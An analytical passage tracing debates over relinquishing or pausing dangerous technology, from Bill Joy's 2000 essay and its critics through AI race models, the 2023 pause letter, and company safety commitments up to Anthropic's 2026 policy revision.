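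Joy proposed several means of enforcement:

- **Verification.** Inspectors would check computer networks as well as physical sites. Joy observed that checking gets harder as forbidden work becomes more difficult to tell apart from legitimate work. Because companies were doing most of the research, they would need new protection for their trade secrets before they let inspectors in.
- **An oath.** Scientists and engineers would adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction, as the physicist Hans Bethe had urged.
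- **Whistleblowing.** They would also report violations, even at high personal cost.
- **Openness.** Laboratories would have to be transparent enough for others to see what they were doing. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

Joy's plan for inspections was weaker than it sounded. He wanted a system like the one for biological weapons "on an unprecedented scale", but the biological weapons treaty had no inspectors, and talks to add them collapsed a year later. The oath would restrain only people with scruples. Whistleblowing has the best record of the four measures, since a defector revealed the scale of the Soviet germ programme, though only 16 years after Biopreparat began.

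Joy never listed the research he wanted stopped. He did not oppose all genetic engineering, since he thought rice with added vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. But he gave no test for distinguishing such work from research that could lead to an engineered plague, so critics could interpret his proposed ban as broadly or narrowly as they liked.

### Would relinquishment disarm the responsible?

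The philosopher Max More replied within weeks, in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). More helped found the institute, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits. He put the chance of worldwide relinquishment at "practically zero", because six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, economic and military benefits. He pointed out that governments had not stopped nuclear weapons from spreading, even though everyone feared them and they were relatively easy to detect.

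Max More thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none because some people would not comply. Careful people would stop, hateful and ambitious people would carry on, and nobody responsible would understand the technology well enough to defend against them. He therefore wanted open societies to speed up their research.

The nuclear example supports More's argument less clearly than he suggests, since far fewer countries have the bomb than Kennedy feared. But a few violators might be enough to cause a catastrophe with a replicating weapon, so his argument does not depend on the nuclear treaty having failed completely.

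Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, agreed with Joy about the dangers and often defended him against people who thought the technologies impossible. But he expected that abandoning whole fields would drive them underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he added that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop progress in all these fields. By then, More had warned that coercive enforcement would turn relinquishment from a fantasy into a "frightening dystopia".

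Joy's own account of the danger strengthens these objections. If knowledge alone is enough to build a weapon, there are no large plants to inspect, and enforcing his treaty would mean watching everyone with the relevant training. Joy wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining and are free to copy. His best reply is that the rule must come before the discovery, because an idea that nobody has had cannot spread. Governments would then need to know in advance which lines of research lead to the weapon.

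The same reasoning makes the objections weaker for any technology that needs rare equipment. An underground group has no access to the large factories, investors and paying customers that a field needs to advance. Inspectors could monitor a few hundred large data centres without reading anyone's private correspondence. The smaller a project can be and still do serious harm, the more oppressive enforcement has to be. Neither Kurzweil nor More distinguished between technologies on this basis.

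Joy had already answered More's call for better defences by arguing that shields would be too slow or too dangerous. Kurzweil offered computer viruses as a counterexample. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but defences kept up, and he put the damage at less than a tenth of 1% of the benefit from computers. He admitted that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but expected a much more vigorous response to anything deadlier. Even a vigorous response may not help, because programmers write a defence after a new virus appears and then restore the damaged files. The first release of an engineered plague, or the first superintelligent machine to escape control, might leave no chance to respond and recover.

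### Kurzweil's narrower version

Kurzweil supported giving up particular dangerous designs while the rest of a field continued, and thought the real disagreement was about the "granularity" of relinquishment. His main example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, that engineers should not build machines able to replicate in a natural environment. Another was a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions. In a design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, each machine would instead have to fetch its instructions from a secure central server, so the operators could stop it from replicating by cutting it off.

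He added regulators, defensive research and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. These measures would restrict technology substantially, and Joy could have accepted most of them, so the two men's positions were closer than the titles of their articles suggest.

A narrow rule restricts much less research than a broad one, but Joy's observation about verification suggests that it is also harder to check. Under a broad ban, any nanotechnology laboratory is a violation, but under Kurzweil's rule an inspector has to establish whether the machines inside can replicate without the server. A dishonest owner could also remove that safeguard after the visit. The planners of 1946 wanted to put every dangerous nuclear plant under international ownership for much the same reason.

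Kurzweil also quoted Kaczynski's claim that nobody can get rid of the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones, because all the parts depend on one another. Kurzweil thought this largely correct and used it to argue against abandoning whole fields. Taken literally, the claim would also defeat his own proposal. Governments have sometimes separated the bad parts from the good, as when they banned germ weapons and kept vaccines.

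A narrow rule for superintelligence might forbid only systems that can copy themselves or improve their own design without permission. It would face the same problem as the rule about replicators, because inspectors would have to know what a system can do as well as where it is.

### The price of giving up research

More's second objection was moral. Billions of people suffer from disease and hunger, and he believed genetic engineering and nanotechnology could relieve them. He described ageing and death as the "serial extinction" of humanity, one person at a time, and accused Joy of ignoring it. He also compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and disbelief risks eternal hell. More thought Joy had made relinquishment look safe by leaving out most of the harm it would do.

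A little over 50 million people died in 2000, just under 1% of the world's population. Even if the new technologies would have saved them all, a one-year delay would save lives on balance if it cut the chance of human extinction by a full percentage point. A 30-year delay would have to cut it by about 25 points. Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of extinction was at least 30%. If Leslie was right, even a 30-year halt could be worthwhile, but only if it removed nearly all of the risk, and More thought it would remove none.

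These sums count only people alive at the time, and counting future generations would make extinction much worse. They also assume that every cure depends on the forbidden research, which is unlikely. Joy set no end date and no clear limits, which left his proposal open to the strongest form of More's objection.

More would have rejected the arithmetic anyway. He wrote that mere survival was not enough, and that relinquishment might be wrong even if it made survival more likely, because the search for knowledge and progress matters too. A person may reasonably risk their own life for that reason, but it is much harder to justify imposing the risk on billions of people who have not agreed to it.

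### Did Joy leave society out?

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the Berkeley researcher Paul Duguid called Joy "no luddite" in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They accused him of tunnel vision, meaning that he predicted the future from technology alone and ignored the courts, regulators, protesters and customers who would change its course.

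Nuclear power is the main example in *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001). In 1940 a physicist predicted that uranium would soon heat every home and power cars from a unit the size of a typewriter. As late as 1974 experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Protest, regulation and accidents had slowed the industry. Genetically modified food met similar resistance. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the maize turned up where it should not have been.

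They also doubted that replicators could spread without limit. Thomas Malthus had calculated that the population, doubling every 25 years, would grow 256-fold in two centuries, but it had grown about sixfold. A replicator needs a suitable environment, and people can change that environment or cut off what the replicator needs. They warned that exaggerating a threat is also dangerous, because frightened societies give up civil liberties.

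Most of this supports rules. Regulators and treaties helped slow nuclear power, and Joy was asking for similar measures. Brown and Duguid recognised this. They called people like Joy "self-unfulfilling prophets", whose warnings prompt society to prevent what they predict, and they wanted new institutions to do this. Their main complaint was that Joy relied too much on the conscience of individual scientists, which is partly unfair because he also proposed inspections.

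Public opposition slowed nuclear power, but during the same decades governments built tens of thousands of nuclear bombs. Society is evidently better at restraining a product that customers and neighbours dislike than one that states want for their own security. Superintelligence could be either, and if governments come to see it mainly as a weapon, the example of nuclear power gives little reason to expect that it can be restrained.

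Brown and Duguid's reassurance about robots has held up poorly. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language, learning or common sense of a five-year-old. Experts at a robotics conference in 2000 rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people at zero on a scale from zero to five. Language models now converse fluently and have helped to prove famous theorems. Brown and Duguid were right that Joy underestimated the steps between a laboratory result and a working nanomachine, but getting from a chess program to a machine that could talk took fewer steps than they expected.

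### Can anyone judge a technology in advance?

Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, thought Joy was asking for something impossible. In *Not By Reason Alone* (MIT Technology Review, 2000), he pointed out that inventors seldom foresee how their inventions will be used. The American defence research agency built the Arpanet, a forerunner of the internet, so that its contractors could share expensive computers. Radar began as a weapon of war and became essential to civil aviation. He thought it arrogant to decide beforehand which technologies to give up, because people cannot agree even in hindsight on whether cars have been good for society.

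Kurzweil (2001), in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, replied that this was irrelevant, because nobody needs to foresee every use of a technology to see the danger if every college biology laboratory can make a new pathogen. This is a good answer, since a chemist can know that a new compound is explosive without knowing what it will be useful for. Anyone who cannot judge a technology's harms in advance also cannot be confident about its benefits.

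Dertouzos answered that technology amplifies both good and bad intentions, and that the ratio of good people to evil ones stays fairly constant. But the danger depends on how much harm each evil person can do, not on the ratio. If one person in a million would kill as many others as possible, there were about 6,000 such people in 2000. The police could deal with them if they had only knives, but any one of them could cause a disaster for everyone with an engineered plague.

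Dertouzos also argued that faster chips would not make machines smarter, and that researchers should wait for evidence that the danger was more than imaginary while staying "ready to stop, when danger is imminent". This advice concedes that stopping is possible and sometimes right. Joy, however, warned that the breakthrough to uncontrolled replication might come suddenly, as the cloning of a mammal had, without a large and visible final step like the first atomic test. Taken seriously, Dertouzos's position is an argument for preparing a pause, because anyone who means to stop at the last moment needs to have inspectors, legal powers and the agreement of rivals in place beforehand.

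### Could engineers guarantee well-behaved robots?

In *Ethical robots* (2008), the logician Selmer Bringsjord focused on the part of Joy's essay about robots and concluded that its argument fails. He allowed that the future may be dark, but he argued that nobody can know this from Joy's reasoning and that people should worry less about robots than about what other people may do with them.

Joy's reasoning has gaps. He reasoned from enough computing power to an intelligent robot, then called it "only a small step" from one such robot to a whole species. He also relied on Kaczynski's claim that nobody could guess how machines would behave if they made all their own decisions.

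Bringsjord (2006) and two colleagues had proposed a way to make that claim false. Engineers would write an ethical code in formal logic, and a robot would act only if it could prove that the code permitted the action. The proofs would also be available in plain English, so people could check them. This could work for a hospital robot with a short list of possible actions. The method is much harder to apply to a system that learns its behaviour from huge amounts of data, because nobody has written down in logic what the system knows or what its actions will cause. It also does not stop other builders from leaving the logic out.

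Joy had doubted such guarantees because he had spent 20 years trying to make computers reliable, with limited success, and thought people tend to overestimate their ability to design things. Bringsjord shows that Joy did not prove disaster likely. But a case for precaution needs only a serious chance of disaster, and a worry about people misusing robots is also a reason for rules.

### The 2014 survey of possible responses

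By December 2014, when Sotala and Yampolskiy published their survey, there were dozens of proposals for dealing with dangerous AGI. They sorted the proposals into actions by society, external constraints on a machine, and constraints within its design. Relinquishment was one of five kinds of action by society.

| Response | Example | The survey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Wait, because AGI is remote | Needs more certainty than anyone has |
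| Integrate machines into society | Property law that protects people and machines | Works only if most of the machines are already safe |
| Regulate research | Review boards, a treaty | Worth supporting, best form unclear |
| Enhance people | Copying human minds onto computers | Possibly useful, but risky |
| Relinquish the technology | Outlaw AGI, limit hardware | Not viable |
| Constrain the machine externally | Confine it to an isolated computer | A first defence against weaker systems |
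| Constrain it by design | Have it learn human values | Among the most promising in the long term |

Enforcement was the main difficulty with regulation. A single country that refused to join could cause a catastrophe, and limits in some countries might encourage others to hurry. Nobody could draw a clear line between AGI and ordinary AI. Researchers who privately thought the rules silly might follow their wording but ignore their purpose. Some authors expected AGI to be far easier to hide than a nuclear programme, though Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that advanced research usually takes large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect.

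They nevertheless supported regulation, because international rules already cover many technologies and an AI arms race seemed one of the worst possible outcomes. They rejected relinquishment because it had the same problems as regulation to a greater degree, and because no society had ever permanently given up such a general and useful technology. Supporters of a ban had cited China's retreat from ocean voyages in the 1400s and Japan's from firearms in the 1600s, but both countries later reversed those decisions.

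The verdict depends heavily on the labels. The survey counted a review board with the power to ban AGI research completely as regulation, but a law against AGI as relinquishment, even if the law would last only until researchers had solved certain problems. The historical argument is that nobody has given up such a technology *for good*. It tells against a permanent ban, but not against a pause, which Japan's long retreat from firearms arguably shows to be possible. (Japan was unusually isolated at the time, rather like Butler's Erewhon.)

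One of the rejected proposals has become more plausible since. The writer Gwern Branwen had pointed out that progress in computing depends on a few very expensive chip factories, which governments could easily find and regulate. That dependence is now a main reason to think that inspectors could detect a large secret AI project.

### The Luddite Award

On 21 December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) published ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award and invited the public to vote. ITIF (2015) said the new Luddites had replaced sledgehammers with something more powerful, "bad ideas", which they used to persuade policymakers to obstruct innovation. The nominees included campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", states that limited automatic licence-plate readers, and the paper industry, which opposed electronic labels. On 19 January 2016 ITIF announced that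 "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse had won with 27% of the vote.

The winners, whom the foundation called a loose coalition of scientists and luminaries, included Musk and Hawking. Musk had compared work on AI to "summoning the demon". Atkinson, the foundation's president, thought such language would reduce support for AI research, and found it ironic that Musk was one of the largest investors in that research.

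Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark had answered before the vote was over. In *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015), they noted that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of modern computing and control theory, had also warned about machines more capable than people. If such men were Luddites, they wrote, "then the word has lost its meaning". They denied wanting to slow AI research and said they wanted safety research to go with it. Some of the hardest safety questions, they said, might take decades to answer. On killer robots, they pointed out that biology and chemistry had flourished despite bans on biological and chemical weapons.

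They also challenged the foundation's prediction about money. They wrote that investment in AI had reached record levels during the two years of public debate about AI risk, including a billion-dollar commitment to the newly founded OpenAI, whose backers included Musk. Investment grew enormously over the next decade too. It might have grown faster without the warnings, but the harm the foundation predicted is hard to find.

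Another critical article, ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, asked whether people were also Luddites if they supported the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The article argued that the honest way to answer a mistaken fear is to point out the mistake. Yet it also speculated that the foundation wanted to please the technology companies that fund it, which questions the foundation's motives without pointing out a mistake. It recalled that the previous year's award had gone to states that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers, so the foundation had defended Musk's company a year before giving him the award.

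The award therefore combined two forms of the Luddite objection. The charge about motives was implicit in its name and list of nominees, and Atkinson withdrew that charge for Musk and Hawking. The reasons he gave were about forgone benefits, an argument that deserves an answer when someone proposes to forbid a technology. But the winners had not proposed to forbid AI. According to International Business Times, the foundation used "neo-Luddite" for people who seek to "hold back the introduction of new technologies". By that definition, the prize went to the wrong people, and Joy would have been a more suitable winner. The foundation had no American bill banning superintelligence to respond to until 2026, when the benefits at stake were much easier to point to.

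## 2013 to 2024: race models, the six-month pause and voluntary promises

In 2013 three researchers published a mathematical model of why teams racing to build powerful AI would neglect safety. In 2023 campaigners asked AI companies to pause for six months, but no leading company agreed. Companies instead made promises, including some to stop at set levels of danger. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withdrew the best-known of these and cited competition as one reason.

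### How a race erodes safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

1. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest value of c − s builds its AI first, because precautions slow a team down.
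4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so the equilibrium is

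s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if that figure is more than 1.

When two teams race with µ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. By the payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each team can then expect a payoff of 1/4, but each would get 1/2 if both took every precaution. Neither can fix this alone, because a team that took every precaution while its rival stayed at one half would win only one race in eight.

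If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions. In the same example, a team of capability x chooses a safety level of x/2. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. With a lead of Δ, it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, because if it were any safer, the runner-up would gain by cutting precautions and overtaking it. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster when µ = 1.

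| Teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. More teams usually raise it, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Risk also falls as skill comes to matter more than haste. If µ is 2 instead of 1, the figures in the first column become 0%, 33% and 42%.

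Surprisingly, knowing how advanced each party is makes the race more dangerous. Inspectors learn this too, but the result doesn't directly count against verification, because the model contains no agreement for them to check. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements as a way to escape the model's equilibrium. The result also depends on the set-up. In Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, described in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

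Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that any team can make its machine completely safe by going slowly. If nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent machine safe, caution by the winner removes much less of the risk than the model implies. The second is that somebody always builds the machine, so the model can compare a careful race with a reckless one but cannot show whether a pause would hold.

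### Katja Grace's case for slowing down

For years, many people who feared that AI might kill everyone hoped to design a safe superintelligence before anyone built a dangerous one. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that they accepted the enormous difficulties of that project but dismissed slowing AI as too ambitious. Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, favoured slowing AI only tentatively, but she was more confident that the idea deserved serious thought.

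Her main evidence is how often societies already hold back valuable technology. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Safety or ethical worries have also slowed nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering. Scientists in most countries avoid human cloning, even though their countries have no explicit agreement to do so. Commercial pressure can be weak even when nobody objects. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria growing, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939.

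These examples show that people do not inevitably build whatever is useful. They are weaker evidence that countries would forgo a technology that might bring military dominance, because a country that licensed a vaccine early or cloned people would gain little power over its neighbours.

Grace also thought critics pictured coordination too narrowly, as a treaty that every party is tempted to break. The whole world avoids eating sand without a treaty, because hardly anyone wants to eat it. If a superintelligent machine would probably kill whoever built it, spreading good information might achieve much of this coordination. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders would produce a decent slowdown.

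How far this goes depends on how likely disaster is. In Grace's simplest game, a player who builds loses 1 unit, and one who builds alone also takes 10 from the other. With no shared danger, building is always the better choice. She then supposes that if either player builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both lose 10. A lone builder now expects −1 and the other player −10. If both build, each expects −6, and if neither does, each gets 0. Each player's best choice is then to do what the other does, as in the assurance game described earlier.

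With these payoffs, the game is a pure arms race when the chance of disaster is below 45%. Above 90%, neither player would build, whatever the other did. This helps Grace's case less than it seems to, because the median researcher in the survey she cites put the chance that AI destroys humanity at only 5 to 10%. She admits that the payoffs are made up. A 10% risk would turn the arms race into an assurance game only if the players considered extinction at least eight times as bad as losing everything to the rival. For a 5% risk, they would have to consider it at least 17 times as bad. Many people would see extinction that way, but a government at odds with its rival might not.

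Later models have the same three ranges. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that two equally capable firms keep racing when the hazard is low, may either race or hold back when it is moderate, and have no stable race when it is high. Faster safety research makes holding back more likely but never rules out racing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the boundaries between the ranges are maximum risks of about 52% and 92% for players who are either always safe or always unsafe. In the experiment, players who fell behind took more risks, which suggests that the laggard in a close race may be harder to restrain than the leader.

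Another of Grace's models lets the benefits of safety work spread to rivals. In one case, the rival does no safety work but gets half the benefit of the careful side's, and AI that does not share human aims has only a 7% chance of causing doom. The careful side still does best by working only on safety, even though this guarantees that it loses the race.

She also answered several objections.

- **The careful would lose.** The blogger Scott Alexander warned that a slowdown would mostly affect the United States and the more responsible companies, leaving the reckless to arrive first. Grace replied that if America would accept limits but for China, then China is in an excellent position to propose them.
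- **It would make enemies.** Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expected regulation to fail because everyone likes jobs and cures, and expected AI researchers to dismiss its supporters as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Grace thought that researchers don't want to destroy the world either, so asking them for caution is no betrayal.
- **It would gain only a year or two.** Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, thought that if the leaders stopped, others would soon catch up. Grace considered even one year valuable, since safety research, public opinion and relations between countries can all change in that time.
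- **It might make things worse.** If chips keep improving while training stops, the first project to restart could make a sudden leap. Grace conceded that arguments for smoother, faster progress might be right, and did not try to settle them.

She answered the charge of Luddism by pointing out that people who like technology still choose between technologies. Rejecting a machine that will probably kill everyone, she argued, is about as Luddite as rejecting radioactive toothpaste. The comparison assumes that the machine is dangerous, which critics dispute.

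### The letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March 2023. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated eight days later, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If they could not arrange one quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit.

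The threshold for the pause was vague. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using training compute to decide which systems were "more powerful", but gave no figure. The pause was supposed to be verifiable, but OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 took, so outsiders had no reliable way to check it.

The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Other signers included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. By the end of March the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories, and the total eventually reached 31,810 signatures. Some early names were false because the letter leaked before the institute was ready to check them.

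Mollman (2023) reported that week that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, would not commit to a pause. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, and it later presented the largest version as better than GPT-4. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, Meta released a model that anyone could download, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI. Gizmodo (2023) called the supposed pause "more like a firing gun".

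OpenAI came closest to doing what the institute wanted, though not because of the letter. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman*. He complained that the letter did not address safety problems in what OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4. A limit on new training runs would not have applied to those products.

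The institute told people worried about foreign competition that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. Gan's later model supports this, since a leader that stops in the model stays ahead for about a year. That result is less reassuring for companies, which may be only a few months apart. There was no penalty for ignoring the request, so a company that paused alone could have fallen behind its rivals without any benefit.

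The letter had more effect on public debate. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that he had signed to make experts' fears known. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credits the letter with making such fears respectable, and reports that voters repeatedly told pollsters they were concerned. This counts against Byrnes's prediction that the public would side with faster progress. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, pointed to China's approval process for chatbots as proof that governments can slow AI when they want to. That process controls what companies release, which is easier to see than what they train.

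### What the critics wanted instead

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the argument about lost benefits most forcefully in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023), which holds that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". By the arithmetic used for Max More's similar objection to Joy, a six-month pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of human extinction by 0.4 percentage points, even if the forbidden training would have saved everyone who died in the meantime. The true threshold is far lower, because the pause would have left existing systems in use.

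A better criticism is that six months might not have cut the risk even by that much. The institute admitted that its wider reforms, such as new regulators and audits, would take longer, but hoped a pause would build the political will for them.

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, from June 2023, Andreessen also questioned the motives of people who support AI rules. He divided them into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who expect to profit from the rules. This is a weak objection to a halt to the most advanced training, which would mainly have restricted the market leaders.

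Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In a Time article that March, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted states to shut down the large computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and lower the limit on compute as methods improved. He wrote that they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

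This plan takes non-compliance more seriously than the letter did, because it includes a penalty and covers states that refuse to join. But enforcing the penalty is risky. The American bombing of Iran's nuclear sites left inspectors unable to see what remained, and a nuclear-armed state could retaliate against an attack on its data centres with much greater force. The threat is credible only if governments already agree with Yudkowsky that the data centre is more dangerous than the war that bombing it might start.

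Another group thought the letter was about the wrong dangers. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues had written the paper on the risks of language models that the letter cites first. In a statement on 31 March 2023, they objected that the letter's references to powerful "digital minds" distracted from harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and flooding the internet with synthetic text. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what they build.

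The institute replied that people can work on both kinds of harm, and its list of reforms included audits, liability and labels for synthetic media. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports that reading about extinction did not make people less worried about present harms. This answers the objection as far as public concern goes, but the experiments did not measure how legislators spend their limited time.

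### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

Companies had made promises about the race before the letter. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. In the 2013 model, the promise would have reduced both the number of teams and the enmity between them.

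The weakness of the promise in OpenAI's charter is that OpenAI decides which rivals qualify and when. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind thinks "Minimal AGI" is likely before 2028, which is at least close to the charter's trigger. But his standard is lower than the charter's, which requires systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. His forecast also isn't about Google DeepMind in particular, and OpenAI has continued to compete.

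The promise remained in OpenAI's charter when the company restructured in October 2025. An agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the new company to publish the charter, which is a much weaker duty than having to keep the promise. The campaigners at Not For Private Gain listed the promise to stop and assist as still in place. In April 2026, Altman (2026) published a new statement of the company's aims, *Our principles*. Euronews (2026) compared it with the charter and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in August, so its status is unclear.

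### Promises to governments

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, protect them from theft, report what the models can and cannot do, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September. None of the companies promised to slow down, and Aguirre called the commitments "not nearly up to the task".

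*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly done to keep their promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about half. For protecting models from theft, the average was only 17%, though companies may have good reasons to keep their security measures secret. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that made part of the reporting promise a legal duty for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

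Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either deliberately or by accident, and agreed to cooperate on understanding the risk. China's signature is evidence against the claim that it will not even discuss the subject, but we can't infer from it whether China would comply with a limit, because the declaration doesn't set one.

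That consensus did not last. China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final declaration, while the United States and Britain refused.

At the Seoul summit, companies also made their strongest joint promise up to then. Sixteen of them, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish safety policies before the Paris meeting. Each company would set the level at which it considered risks intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The companies also judged their own compliance.

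Many signatories published safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies in 2025, although xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit. Companies were less consistent in disclosing information about particular models. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any details of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

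### Company policies with a stopping point

Anthropic had published the first major policy of this kind in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability and matched each to safeguards. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards are not ready. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months.

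The policy changed what the company did, at least while complying was not too hard. Anthropic (2026) reports that it improved its filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons to meet its own standard, which it began applying in May 2025. California, New York and the European Union have started to require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. Those laws make the disclosure part of the voluntary system compulsory, but they don't include the duty to stop.

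On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. It also gave reasons besides competition.

One reason was that danger levels had proved hard to recognise. The company's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue confidently that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. This difficulty is a serious problem for any rule with a danger threshold, including a legal one. Another reason was that some safeguards may be beyond any single company. RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

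Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defends the change mainly by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the promise before the promise had forced it to stop.

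Under the new policy, whether the company delays depends on its rivals. This applies to a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
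- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

The first condition is close to the public-information equilibrium of 2013, in which the leader is only as safe as its lead permits. The second is how a player should behave in an assurance game, and it is better than racing unconditionally. But it doesn't apply without strong evidence about competitors' private work, which no inspector currently collects, and Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough. OpenAI had added a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

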